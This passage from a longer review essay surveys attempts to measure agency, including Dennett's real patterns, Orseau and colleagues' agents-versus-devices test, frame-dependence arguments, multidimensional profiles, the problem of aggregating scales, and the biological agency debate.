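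That makes the measurement laborious but not impossible. If the second mouse has settled habits, an experimenter can treat it as part of the first mouse's environment. If it adapts, the experimenter needs a model of both, and Jørgensen and colleagues show that such models can work. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They then tried to predict the results by treating each country as a single agent with its own utility function. Compared with a simple baseline, this cut the prediction error by 95% under one voting system and by 89% under voting for the median. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the predictions were 9% worse than the baseline. The accuracy of such predictions can even indicate how far a group behaves as one agent. However, this was a simulation with well-behaved utilities, and it was much simpler than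 a real market.

Rajcic and Søgaard's strongest objection concerns how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or only to stop another mouse from eating it. If these goals lead to the same behaviour in an experiment, they get the same score. We can separate some of them by changing the situation, such as by swapping the cheese for bread, but there will always be other goals that the new experiment doesn't separate.

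In CliffWorld, for example, when the official goal covered four squares, the program's behaviour scored 18.9 for that goal and 35.4 for a narrower one that the search had found. The programmers had computed the best behaviour for the wider goal, so the highest score did not identify what the program was built to do.

This objection shows that MEG can't identify a system's one true goal. It is weaker against MEG as a measure of how well a particular goal accounts for behaviour, because two people who agree on the goal, the list of actions and the setting will calculate the same score. But the mouse's behaviour doesn't determine which goal, list or setting they should agree on.

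## Agency as something relative to an observer

If a system's behaviour doesn't determine which goal, list of actions or setting to use, someone has to choose them. Many researchers conclude from this that agency is relative to an observer, but they disagree about how much can still be measured.

### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett, whose view of goals inspired MEG, distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. From the intentional stance, we predict that it will do what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires. People playing against a chess computer mostly take the intentional stance. As Dennett notes in *Intentional Systems*, they generally switch to the physical stance when the machine doesn't work, for example because it is unplugged.

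This can make goals sound like convenient fictions, but Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that they are more than that. He considers a picture made of 900 black or white dots, which takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the dots form regular black and white bars, sending a description of the bars plus a list of exceptions can take fewer bits. If a random quarter of the dots are wrong, the exceptions take about 730 bits, so the description still saves some. If half are wrong, it saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data in full, whether or not anyone has found that description.

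Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a single rule. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it is on at the next step. Otherwise it is off. Enough cells, perhaps 10 trillion, could form a working computer that plays chess. We could predict its moves perfectly by applying the rule to every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps. Or we could assume it will make the best chess move, and usually be right with very little effort. The rule determines everything in this world, so goals add nothing to its physics, but they are still a real pattern in Dennett's sense because they compress an enormous amount of detail.

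Compression can be quantified, which is encouraging for measuring agency. But Dennett doesn't think there is always one best description. One observer may use a simple pattern and tolerate many errors, while another uses a complicated pattern and makes fewer. If both could get rich by betting on their predictions, he sees no reason to call only one of the patterns real.

### Devices and agents

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a "device" by rules that link inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by the goal it pursues. We can describe any system either way, so they calculate which kind of description makes its behaviour more probable.

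Their test system is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If it is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and what is directly in front of it. That gives 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ ways of assigning a move to each. If it is an agent, it takes a shortest route to one of the balloons but sometimes makes a mistake.

Orseau and colleagues average the predictions of all the devices, weighted by how probable each device was beforehand, and do the same for the agents. They call these averages mixtures. If agents and devices were equally probable to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

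P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agents) / [P(moves | agents) + P(moves | devices)]

They report the negative log likelihood of each mixture, which is −ln of the probability the mixture gave to the moves. A lower number means a better fit.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
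| Took a roundabout route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight run to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the agent description was still strongly favoured.

The method classified the random moves as a device with 92% probability. This is misleading because neither of the two descriptions fits the moves, but the method has to divide all the probability between them. Guessing each of the four moves with equal probability for all 100 steps would have scored 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, better than either mixture.

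The verdict also depends on the observer's starting assumptions. Someone who thought agents were a thousand times rarer than devices would be almost undecided after the straight run. Which agents the observer considers can matter even more. In one trial, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The device mixture scored 64.5 and agents with a fixed goal scored a worse 92.1, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, the agent score improved to 30.3 and the verdict reversed, although the triangle's path was the same.

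Watching for longer reduces the effect of the starting odds. In an invented example, the triangle crosses open floor in a straight line towards one balloon, and no other move would be as good. Orseau and colleagues' formulas put the odds in favour of an agent at about 6.5 to 1 after 10 steps, 21 to 1 after 20 and 440 to 1 after 100. As with MEG, the odds rise because there is more evidence of agency, not because the triangle has become more of an agent.

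More evidence doesn't always settle the matter, however. Orseau and colleagues also consider counting every possible computer program as a device, with each extra bit of length halving a program's prior probability. One such program could include a general method for pursuing goals, so every agent would also be a device, with a description longer only by the fixed length of that method. If the method takes 1,000 bits to write down, no amount of observation can favour the agent description by more than about 1,000 bits.

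Orseau and colleagues also suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. But this might penalise devices so heavily that everything looks like an agent, so they propose a compensating penalty on agents. Because the observer has to decide how large these penalties should be, they call their definition of agency relative.

### Interpretation maps

An observer could use a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that we know both, and ask whether we can consistently read the system's internal states as beliefs about a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the true state of the world and has to infer it from signals.

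Their method uses an interpretation map, ψ, which assigns a belief to each internal state m. The map has to meet two conditions:

ψ(m′) = the belief that Bayes' rule gives, starting from ψ(m) and the latest signal

output(m) = the best action for someone who believes ψ(m)

Here m′ is the state that follows m. Biehl and Virgo's example is a machine whose state is a single number between 0 and 1, which it updates by a fixed formula whenever it receives signal 1 or signal 2. If the number starts at 0.5 and signal 2 arrives twice, it falls to 0.12 and then to about 0.105. We could stop at this numerical description, but these values are also exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for one of two hidden states in a decision problem from 1978. The machine switches from one output to the other at 0.1188, where the best action in that problem changes.

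Unlike Dennett's test, this one requires an interpretation to be consistent but not to help us predict anything. The beliefs don't have to be correct either, so a delivery drone with a wrong map could pass as long as it drew the right conclusions from that map. Biehl and Virgo therefore use the word "agent" for the system together with an interpretation, not for the system alone.

In a description of this research for its funder, the John Templeton Foundation, the researchers wrote that we can consistently interpret some systems as agents but not others. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, a later paper that considers only behaviour, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) define success as an event that may happen at any step, and the agent's goal as making it happen at least once. But they let the observer attribute any goal and any beliefs about the environment, and found that every system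 then behaves optimally for some combination of the two.

For some systems the attribution may be trivial, like the goal of getting cheese in a corridor that has none. But any deterministic system can also be given an attribution that fits only its actual behaviour. We can suppose it believes that it will lose all chance of success if it ever does anything else. We would then say that a rock rolling down a hill believes it must follow exactly that path. No goal can single out random behaviour in this way, because if tossing a coin between two actions is optimal, each action is also optimal by itself.

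*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the companion paper with the proofs, therefore questions whether we can in principle distinguish agents from non-agents by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task. McGregor and colleagues cite Orseau and colleagues' method as one that faces this challenge.

The beliefs we attribute to an agent also depend on the goal we attribute to it. Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once and has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step. If it succeeds, it enters environment X, where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, it enters environment Y, where only action B would bring success. It can't tell which environment it is in. It should choose B, because in X it has already succeeded. An onlooker who saw it choose B without knowing its goal might conclude that it believed it was in Y, even though X is nine times as likely.

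The result is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that optimal behaviour picks out agents as a special class, but it is less of a problem for a method that restricts the goals or penalises complicated ones. A description of the rock's supposed belief is at least as long as a description of its path, so the belief isn't a real pattern by Dennett's standard. Millhouse (2021) similarly proposes that if a system really has a pattern, a short program should be enough to work out the interpretation from the physical system. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework can't yet distinguish better attributions from worse ones.

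They suspect that the solution lies in the limits of real agents, which they illustrate with a forgetful driver. In a simple version, the driver wants the second exit from a road but can't tell the exits apart or remember passing one. Always turning means taking the first exit, and never turning means missing both. Tossing a coin at each exit gives a 1 in 4 chance of success, the best anyone without a memory can do. Once we assume this limit, random behaviour can be the single best way to pursue a goal after all. But the observer now has to choose which limits to assume.

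### Four choices

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, meaning a set of choices that the observer has to make first. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, but treat having a goal and adapting to pursue it as separate conditions. This gives four conditions, and they argue that each requires a choice:

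1. *Boundary.* Someone using a stick could count as an agent with or without the stick. For a learning program, we could put the random number generator inside or outside the agent. The best policy can change depending on where we draw the line.
2. *Source of action.* When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the wall moves but isn't the source of the movement. One method for finding such sources uses a causal model, but the same system can appear to contain an agent under one choice of variables and no agent under another.
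3. *Goal.* If a broken thermostat sets the room to 20 °C whatever happens, we could say that this is its goal. A reward function that gives zero for everything fits every possible behaviour. To rule out such goals, we need a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or ones that help us predict.
4. *Adaptation.* A working thermostat is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule it follows has to change.

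They conclude that agency depends on the frame because each condition for agency does. They describe the argument as purely philosophical, without a rigorous definition of a frame or a formal proof.

Abel and colleagues' conclusion covers every system, but their evidence doesn't. They claim only that two plausible choices sometimes give different answers about the source of action. They claim the same about adaptation for many systems, and about goals for nearly all. A living cell is the obvious candidate for an exception, because Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a cell draws its own boundary and has its own norms. Abel and colleagues don't discuss how a cell builds its own membrane.

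Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that someone has to make them. Drawing a bacterium's boundary at its membrane is surely better than drawing it through the middle of the cell. They leave open which principles should guide the choice of frame, and mention predictive power as one possibility. If some principle turned out to be clearly best, agency would still depend on a frame, but the choice of frame would not be arbitrary.

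### Relative but exact

A quantity can depend on a frame of reference and still be real. If someone walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 metres per second, their velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Both numbers are equally correct, and neither is subjective. Anyone can convert one to the other by adding or subtracting the train's velocity, without knowing anything else about the person walking.

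Entropy also depends on a choice. According to *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026), the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed that entropy measures our ignorance of a system's microscopic state, not its disorder. On this view, the choice is which variables to use to describe the system. Suppose a partition separates equal amounts of two gases, and we remove it. Entropy rises by one bit per molecule for someone who can tell the gases apart, because each molecule could now be in either half, but it doesn't rise for someone who can't.

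Both numbers are useful. The first person could have used the mixing to do work, given a membrane that lets only one of the gases through. The second person couldn't have, as their figure of zero implies.

Entropy also has a conversion rule. The entropy of a detailed description equals the entropy of a coarser one plus the average uncertainty that remains once we know the coarser one. A fair die has log₂ 6, or about 2.58, bits of entropy. Whether it lands odd or even accounts for 1 bit, and which of the three odd or even numbers comes up accounts for the other 1.58. Unlike the rule for velocity, this rule requires information about the die. If the die were loaded, we could not calculate the remaining entropy from the entropy of odd and even alone.

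Observers can account for some differences between their agency frames as easily as they convert velocities. Changing the unit of utility doesn't affect MEG. In Orseau and colleagues' method, observers who start with different odds on agents and devices can convert each other's results by multiplication, without looking at the triangle again. But no such formula converts the 92.1 for agents with fixed goals into the 30.3 for agents that can change their goals, so we have to recalculate from the triangle's path. Moving a system's boundary generally causes the same problem.

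Dennett gives a reason to doubt that a general conversion rule exists. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared different interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thinks the analogy is flawed. In his example, Brown and Jones have different theories about what a woman called Ella believes and wants. They agree on most of her behaviour, but one might expect her to order steak and the other lobster. Each is sometimes right where the other is wrong, and over time they do equally well. No conversion rule could reconcile the two theories, because their predictions differ. Dennett argues that no deeper fact need determine which theory is correct.

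But Brown and Jones agree that Ella is an agent and disagree about what she wants. If their theories compress her behaviour equally well, they could also agree on how much agency she has. This suggests, though Dennett doesn't draw the conclusion, that the amount of agency might vary less between observers than the goals and beliefs they attribute to the agent.

Computer science has something close to a general rule for descriptions. If we measure a description by the length of the shortest program that produces it, observers who use different programming languages can disagree about that length by at most a fixed amount, whatever system they describe. That amount is roughly the length of a program that translates between their languages. But the same reasoning produced the 1,000-bit limit on how far we can favour agents over devices. The translator might also be longer than the whole record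 of a thermostat's behaviour, and then the limit wouldn't help us much.

Agency therefore seems more like entropy than velocity. Observers who agree on a frame can calculate the same score, but converting it to another frame may require new information about the system. A score is incomplete without its frame, just as a velocity of 31 metres per second is incomplete without a reference point. Entropy is still useful because, for each choice of variables, we can use it to calculate how much work someone who controls those variables can extract. A measure of agency would need to predict something comparable for the people who use each frame.

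### Why observers agree

People mostly agree about what is an agent, even without a conversion rule or much discussion of frames. They treat humans as agents and rocks as non-agents. In *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?*, Wentworth accepts the intentional stance but argues that it leaves this agreement unexplained. The title refers to how unrelated lineages of animals have repeatedly evolved into crabs. Once biologists knew that the lineages were separate, they expected crabs to differ and were surprised by the similarities. Likewise, if agency is subjective, the agreement between observers needs explaining.

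Wentworth makes the same point about probability. Bayesians treat probabilities as subjective, and the rules of probability allow someone to believe that the sun is less likely to rise the more often it has risen. Yet in practice, people agree that a die lands on 2 about a sixth of the time. Wentworth suggests that in such cases the world usually has some structure that is useful to recognise for many different goals, but doesn't try to identify the structure behind agency in the post.

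Observers may agree that humans are agents and rocks are not because of real differences between humans and rocks. Anyone who shares a room with a person will do badly if they ignore what the person wants, whatever their own goals are. But most of the observers we know of are human, with similar brains and needs, so their agreement might reflect what they share as well as what they observe. A better test would be whether very different observers, such as animals or separately trained AI programs, pick out the same systems as agents.

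Agreement about easy cases also doesn't provide a scale. People agreed that fire is hotter than ice long before they could say by how much. Wentworth warns that whether people agree is an empirical question, and that they may agree less than they think, as seems to happen with "consciousness". Since people are bad at defining their own concepts, Wentworth recommends asking them for examples rather than definitions. For agency, this would mean asking many people to compare thermostats, bacteria and firms, where agreement is much less certain.

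### Variables that a system makes for itself

Another way to limit the observer's role is to let the system determine the variables. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, distinguish an observer's coarse-graining from an "internal" coarse-graining that the system carries out itself. A cell's molecules can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, but the cell's chemistry responds to far fewer differences between those arrangements. Horibe and Suzuki argue that these differences matter to the cell whether or not a biologist studies them.

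They require both internal coarse-graining and "downward causation", in which the resulting large-scale variables constrain the small-scale parts. They don't mean a new physical force. A cell membrane, for example, restricts where molecules can go, although each molecule still obeys the ordinary laws of physics.

Horibe and Suzuki's best example is *E. coli*, which uses a rise in temperature as a cue to prepare for a fall in oxygen, by suppressing genes it needs for respiration. When experimenters reversed the usual relationship between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker link between temperature and these genes. Horibe and Suzuki take this as evidence that the link belongs to the bacterium's own organisation and isn't just part of an observer's description.

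They then define two gaps. The internal gap is the difference between the state a system anticipates and the state that occurs, and the system can use this difference to correct itself. The external gap is the difference between the system's own dynamics and an observer's model of them. They look for the external gap by changing the environment and checking whether the system reorganises itself in ways that a fixed model of its goals would not predict.

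On this basis, Horibe and Suzuki rank several systems. A rolling stone has neither internal coarse-graining nor downward causation, the two halves of the loop. A Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, has downward causation but no internal coarse-graining. Large language models have both, but Horibe and Suzuki deny them agency because designers set the objectives that shaped them. A bacterium has minimal agency and humans have the most.

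These judgements still depend on an observer. A governor's arms reduce the motion of an entire engine to a single angle, and a thermostat's sensor reduces the motion of countless air molecules to a single reading. Horibe and Suzuki say that the governor works by direct physical coupling instead of compressing information, but someone has to decide where coupling ends and compression begins. They also concede that the measures they would use to check for the loop are still external evaluations.

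The verdict on language models raises a different problem, because it depends on where a system came from. If engineers built an exact molecular copy of a bacterium, it would swim, feed and repair itself just as the original does. If design by someone else rules out agency, the copy would have none, even though no measurement of its present behaviour or chemistry could distinguish it from the original. Horibe and Suzuki could reply that the copy maintains itself from then on, but that would make agency depend on present organisation, and a designed program with the same kind of organisation should then qualify too.

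Their approach is more convincing as a way of ruling out frames. If a bacterium has no receptor or other mechanism that responds to the difference between two chemicals, we shouldn't explain its movements by a preference for one of them. Experimenters can test this by swapping the chemicals and checking whether anything inside the cell changes. These experiments can narrow the choice of variables without relying on an observer's taste, but they don't determine how to combine the remaining variables into an amount of agency.

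## Agency as several quantities, or as none

Some researchers think agency consists of several traits, each of which needs its own scale. There may be no right way to combine these scales. Other researchers doubt that biologists need the concept of agency at all.

### Four concepts of an agent

The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha finds four concepts of an agent in use:

- A minimal agent does things, instead of only having things happen to it. When a rat moves its paw towards a lever, the immediate cause is inside the rat. When a scientist moves the rat's paw, the cause is outside.
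- An intelligent agent, a concept from AI, senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response.
- A rational agent, a concept from economics, chooses consistently enough to behave as if it were maximising a utility function. For instance, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.
- An intentional agent acts on beliefs, desires and intentions.

Thermostats and bacteria count as intelligent agents but not as intentional ones. These concepts of agency can't all be ranked from least to most demanding, because some can apply without the others. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea acts on desires but isn't rational in the economist's sense, while a simple program that always picks the larger of two numbers is rational in that sense but has no desires. Whether the person or the program has more agency depends on the concept we choose.

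Some of the measures described also seem to belong to different concepts. MEG measures how well a utility function accounts for a system's choices, which is something like rational agency. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's semantic information is about staying in existence, which isn't on Okasha's list. Okasha notes that none of the four concepts singles out organisms, since an immune system also senses and responds, and suggests that they leave out autonomy.

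### Eight dimensions

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, split agency more finely. They want to know when we can say that an organism as a whole, and not one of its parts or its surroundings, causes what it does. They propose eight criteria:

1. *Thermodynamic autonomy.* The system has a boundary and stays out of equilibrium with its surroundings.
2. *Persistence.* It lasts long enough to have effects.
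3. *Endogenous activity.* It starts some of its activity itself.
4. *Holistic integration.* Its parts depend on each other so heavily that no single part explains its behaviour.
5. *Low-level indeterminacy.* The state of its smallest components doesn't completely fix what happens next.
6. *Multiple realisability.* Many small-scale arrangements have the same large-scale effect. For example, many neurons fire after receiving enough signals in a short period, whatever the exact timing of each signal.
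7. *Historicity.* Past evolution and learning explain why it responds as it does.
8. *Agent-level normativity.* Things can go well or badly for the whole system, not just for its parts.

Bacteria illustrate the fourth criterion. Biologists know the pathway that connects a bacterium's receptors to its flagella, but this pathway alone does not determine how the bacterium swims. The same chemical signal can lead to different movements depending on the cell's metabolic state, which experimenters usually hold constant.

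Potter and Mitchell treat each criterion as a matter of degree. They conclude that no single parameter can quantify agency and that systems have different "agency profiles", which may change over a lifetime. They suggest researchers could adapt existing measures of integration and autonomy to fill in these profiles, but they don't score any organism.

Potter and Mitchell's eight criteria would need some work before anyone could use them for scoring. One of them, low-level indeterminacy, comes from quantum physics, so it applies to a rock as much as to a bacterium and can't help us rank the two. Potter and Mitchell also say the criteria overlap and depend on each other, so adding up eight scores would count some traits more than once.

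### Three classes of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look for a single trait that every agent must have. They think behaviour alone is a poor guide, because the best poker player can lose with bad cards. They therefore classify systems by how they turn an input, I, into a response, R, with some random noise, ε:

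Class I: R = α × I + ε

Class II: R = T[I] + ε

Class III: Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, where Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

A Class I system has no memory and passes on its input, perhaps amplified by a factor α. A Class II system transforms its input by a fixed rule, T, and its response can depend on earlier inputs. In a Class III system, the rule changes depending on how the system has responded so far. Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though they don't claim that all Class III systems are.

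They simulated one device of each class and plotted its output against its input. The Class I device was a simplified thermostat, and its points stayed on two fixed lines. The Class II device was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltage or current. It traced the same loop repeatedly, which shows that its response depended on the recent past. The Class III device was a memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity, and its loop gradually drifted. An experimenter could look for the same patterns in a living cell or a computer chip.

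As a measure of agency, this is an ordinal scale with only three positions, and it puts a person and an adjustable circuit component in the same top class. The line between Class II and Class III also depends on how we describe the system. An ordinary memristor's resistance changes with use, but Kagan and colleagues count its rule as fixed because the equations that govern the change stay the same. The adaptive memristor also obeys fixed equations, only with more variables. If we treat its sensitivity as part of its internal state, it becomes a Class II system. The same is true of any Class III system whose adaptation rule, G, is fixed. Kagan and colleagues reject the view that agency depends on a reference frame, because agency would then no longer be an objective feature of a system. But their own classification seems to require deciding what counts as a change of rule, which is one of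 the choices that Abel and colleagues described.

### Systems that no one can rank

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, accept that some systems may have no order at all. They separate four conditions, and use "agency" for only one of them:

- *Autonomy* means that a system rebuilds the structures it depends on, while taking in matter and energy from outside.
- *Goal-directedness* means that it tends to preserve or restore the conditions in which it can survive.
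- *Agency* means that it adjusts its dealings with its environment in anticipation of what may happen.
- *Open-endedness* means that it can change what it senses, what it can do and what counts as success.

López-Díaz and Gershenson start from a diagram of a cell-like system, with arrows that show which components make, maintain or control which others. Deleting arrows produces simpler systems, down to a single chemical reaction. One system ranks above another only if it has all of the other's arrows and some more. This is a partial order, so some pairs are unranked. For example, one chemical network might retain traces of its past but be unable to rebuild itself, while another rebuilds itself but can't sense its surroundings. Neither has all of the other's arrows, so neither ranks higher. López-Díaz and Gershenson consider such unranked pairs a substantive result, not a defect of their scheme.

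They also propose ways to measure some of these traits. One is the Semantic Closure Index, which concerns a system's "interpreters", the parts that turn signals into effects:

index = Σ W(i) × internal(i) × functional(i) / Σ W(i)

W(i) is how much interpreter i matters for survival. Internal(i) is 1 if the system makes and maintains that interpreter itself and 0 if not. Functional(i) is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts sensing or control. Suppose a cell has a receptor, a signalling pathway and a motor that matter equally. If the cell builds all three, it scores 1. If an experimenter has to supply the motor, the cell scores 2/3. A thermostat scores 0, because a factory made its sensor and switch.

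A second measure, in bits, is how much information a system's sensing gives about its later actions, and its actions about its later sensing. A third is how much better we can predict the system's actions if we know its internal states that represent possible futures. López-Díaz and Gershenson present these measures as first approximations for future experiments. They want researchers to report them side by side, because a well-engineered machine could score high on the second without building any of its own parts.

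### Combining the dimensions

Comparing the overall agency of two systems requires combining the entries in each profile. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, explain why this can go wrong. Their examples include democracy, which depends on turnout, civil liberties and the fairness of elections. Some dimensions of such a concept may have a ratio scale while others have only an ordinal scale.

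Suppose we score a bacterium and a chess program on two dimensions. Foresight is the average number of steps ahead that a system takes into account, which is a ratio scale. Self-maintenance has only an ordinal scale. We then add the scores:

| | Self-maintenance | Foresight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Chess program | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The chess program comes out ahead. But since only the order of the self-maintenance scores matters, we could just as well call the bacterium's level 10:

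| | Self-maintenance | Foresight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Chess program | 1 | 6 | 7 |

Now the bacterium is ahead, although neither system has changed. Multiplying the scores doesn't help, because the products change from 4 against 6 to 10 against 6. Multiplying would preserve the ranking if both dimensions had ratio scales and all scores were positive, since a change of unit would then multiply every product by the same factor. But a system with a zero on either dimension would get a product of zero, however high its score on the other.

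Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya that rules out cleverer formulas too, under certain conditions. It applies to three or more systems and at least two groups of dimensions, where we can't compare a score in one group with a score in another. Each group can have an ordinal, interval or ratio scale. We want an overall ranking that leaves no pair unranked, never runs in circles, and does the following:

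- It works for every possible combination of scores.
- It treats two systems as equal if they have the same score on every dimension.
- It compares two systems using only their own scores.
- It puts one system above another if the first scores higher on every dimension.
- It never reverses a clear ranking because of an arbitrarily small change in the scores.
- It stays the same when we rescale any group in a way its scale type permits.

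Khmelnitskaya proved that a ranking can do all this only if one group of dimensions decides every comparison and the others don't count, even as tie-breakers.

The bacterium and the chess program illustrate this. If both dimensions matter and the ranking has no sudden jumps, some amount of foresight should exactly make up for the program's poor self-maintenance. Suppose that amount is 6, so the bacterium's scores for self-maintenance and foresight, (4, 1), tie with the program's, (1, 6). Relabelling 4 as 10 must not break the tie, so (10, 1) also ties with (1, 6). But then (10, 1) ties with (4, 1), so more self-maintenance makes no difference after all.

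One response is to leave some pairs unranked, as López-Díaz and Gershenson do. Another is to let small changes have large effects. For example, we could rank systems by self-maintenance first and use foresight only to break ties. A chemical droplet that could barely repair itself would then have more agency than any chess program that couldn't repair itself at all. Hedden and Nebel find such priorities implausible for many concepts and are sympathetic to the view that any two things should be comparable.

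They prefer to reject the condition about rescaling. If the numbers for the length, width and height of some boxes all double, the boxes may have doubled in each dimension, or someone may have switched from inches to half-inches. Without units, we can't tell which. The argument about the bacterium depends on mistaking a new label for a real increase. It introduces 10 as a new label for the bacterium's existing level, then treats it as a higher level than 4. If we rank the levels themselves instead of the numbers, a change of label gives us no reason to think that a higher level would leave the tie in place.

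This reply is convincing, and it means that a single score for agency is possible in principle. But it doesn't provide a method for finding one, and Hedden and Nebel suspect that there is no general method. Someone would still have to work out how much foresight makes up for a given lack of self-maintenance.

In physics, laws determine how to combine different properties into one quantity. Momentum and kinetic energy both combine mass and speed, but neither is the single correct measure of motion. An 80-kilogram person walking at 1 metre per second has 20 times the momentum of a 10-gram bullet moving at 400 metres per second, but the bullet has 20 times the kinetic energy. Momentum determines how long a given force takes to stop an object, and kinetic energy determines how far the object travels before it stops. Laws about agency might likewise determine how to combine foresight with self-maintenance,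 and the right combination might differ by purpose. Until someone finds such laws, whoever designs an agency score chooses the weights.

### The case against biological agency

Some critics think the search for dimensions is misguided because there is nothing to measure. In *Biological agency* (2025), DiFrisco and Gawne call agency "a concept without a research program". They are responding to biologists and philosophers who say that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that mechanisms and natural selection can't explain. DiFrisco and Gawne find no evidence that this view can advance experimental research. They think complex feedback mechanisms, which evolved by natural selection, explain the same phenomena better.

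Of DiFrisco and Gawne's arguments, the one about circularity matters most for measurement. Suppose we see a bacterium reach some sugar and infer that sugar was its goal. If we then say that it reached the sugar because that was its goal, we have explained nothing. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that goals have to correspond to something detectable besides the outcomes of behaviour, and doubt that we can find it without appealing to natural selection. Bacteria that moved towards sugar left more descendants, so bacteria today move towards it too. But if that history is what makes sugar a goal, DiFrisco and Gawne say, then goal-directedness in simple organisms is just adaptation.

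The science writer Philip Ball defends the concept of agency in *A response to ‘Biological agency’* and accuses its critics of a category error. He agrees that some supporters of agency have made the claims these critics attack, but he sees agency as a phenomenon that needs a mechanistic explanation, not a rival to one. Melting, for example, is still real even though we can describe it as thermal motion overcoming the bonds between water molecules.

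Ball also thinks that adaptation explains less than DiFrisco and Gawne suggest. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not which way a particular hare will turn or when a fox will give up. Similarly, calling hunger an adaptation doesn't explain how the brain represents it or how it changes what an animal does. For Ball, organisms get their goals from natural selection, and a theory of agency should explain how they prioritize those goals and act on them.

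He is right that an evolutionary origin doesn't make a trait unreal or explain how it works. He has more trouble answering the charge of circularity, which he calls "a good point". He can point to decision-making circuits in the fox's brain, but he then extends the argument to a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, and suggests that its movements track its prey. Phages can't propel themselves and mostly reach bacteria by drifting into them. The critics were worried about this kind of mistake, because it is easy to see a chase where there isn't one.

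The comparison with melting also sets a high standard. Physicists can measure the temperature at which a solid melts and the heat it absorbs, and they use the same concept for ice, iron and wax, although these are made of different materials. A score for agency would be as useful if it predicted how bacteria, mice and firms respond to an obstacle without anyone having to study each one's mechanism separately. Such a score would answer the critics even if mechanisms fully explained every case, just as temperature is useful even though the motion of molecules fully explains it.

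López-Díaz and Gershenson try to answer the objection with experiments. They suggest disabling a part that a system supposedly maintains for itself and checking whether the system restores or replaces it. If it can't, the claim that the system is autonomous weakens. This makes the claim testable, but DiFrisco and Gawne could accept every result and describe it as feedback and repair. The disagreement would then be mostly about the word "agency", and researchers would still need a way to measure the repair.

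The two sides still disagreed sharply in July 2026, when Ball returned to the dispute in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* DiFrisco told him that the idea of organisms devising their own goals is untestable unless the organisms can report their mental states. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work DiFrisco and Gawne had criticised, replied that she means a physical capacity that involves no conscious desire, and that its existence is a testable hypothesis. Okasha said that "agency" is very often just a fancy synonym for the ability to respond flexibly. Ball conceded that there is not yet a proper theory of agency that could support a research programme.

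The supporters also disagree with each other. In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) argues that agency is a real property that comes in degrees. But he rejects the literal claim that developing organisms purposively control their own development, because the evidence doesn't support it. He told Quanta Magazine that the best way to make agency scientific would be to develop empirical indicators for its different dimensions.

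### The participation criterion

Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, think that goals are real but set a strict test for theories about them. Their "participation criterion" says that it must in principle be possible to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from other behaviour by measurement. They also require that the difference not consist of physiological processes that we can already explain without mentioning goals. Suppose Sid climbs a hill because he wants to, and a process in his brain is enough to cause the climbing. Froese and colleagues worry that his wanting to climb would then contribute nothing.

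Froese and colleagues argue that two well-known theories fail. One is Swenson's "law of maximum entropy production", which holds that systems take whichever available path raises entropy fastest. It identifies goals with a tendency found in swirling currents in a heated liquid as well as in animals, so having a goal makes no distinctive difference. The other is Deacon's "autogen", a hypothetical chemical system in which two processes sustain each other. More generally, they worry that if a theory equates goals with organisational constraints of this kind, and the constraints fully explain what the system does, the goal is superfluous.

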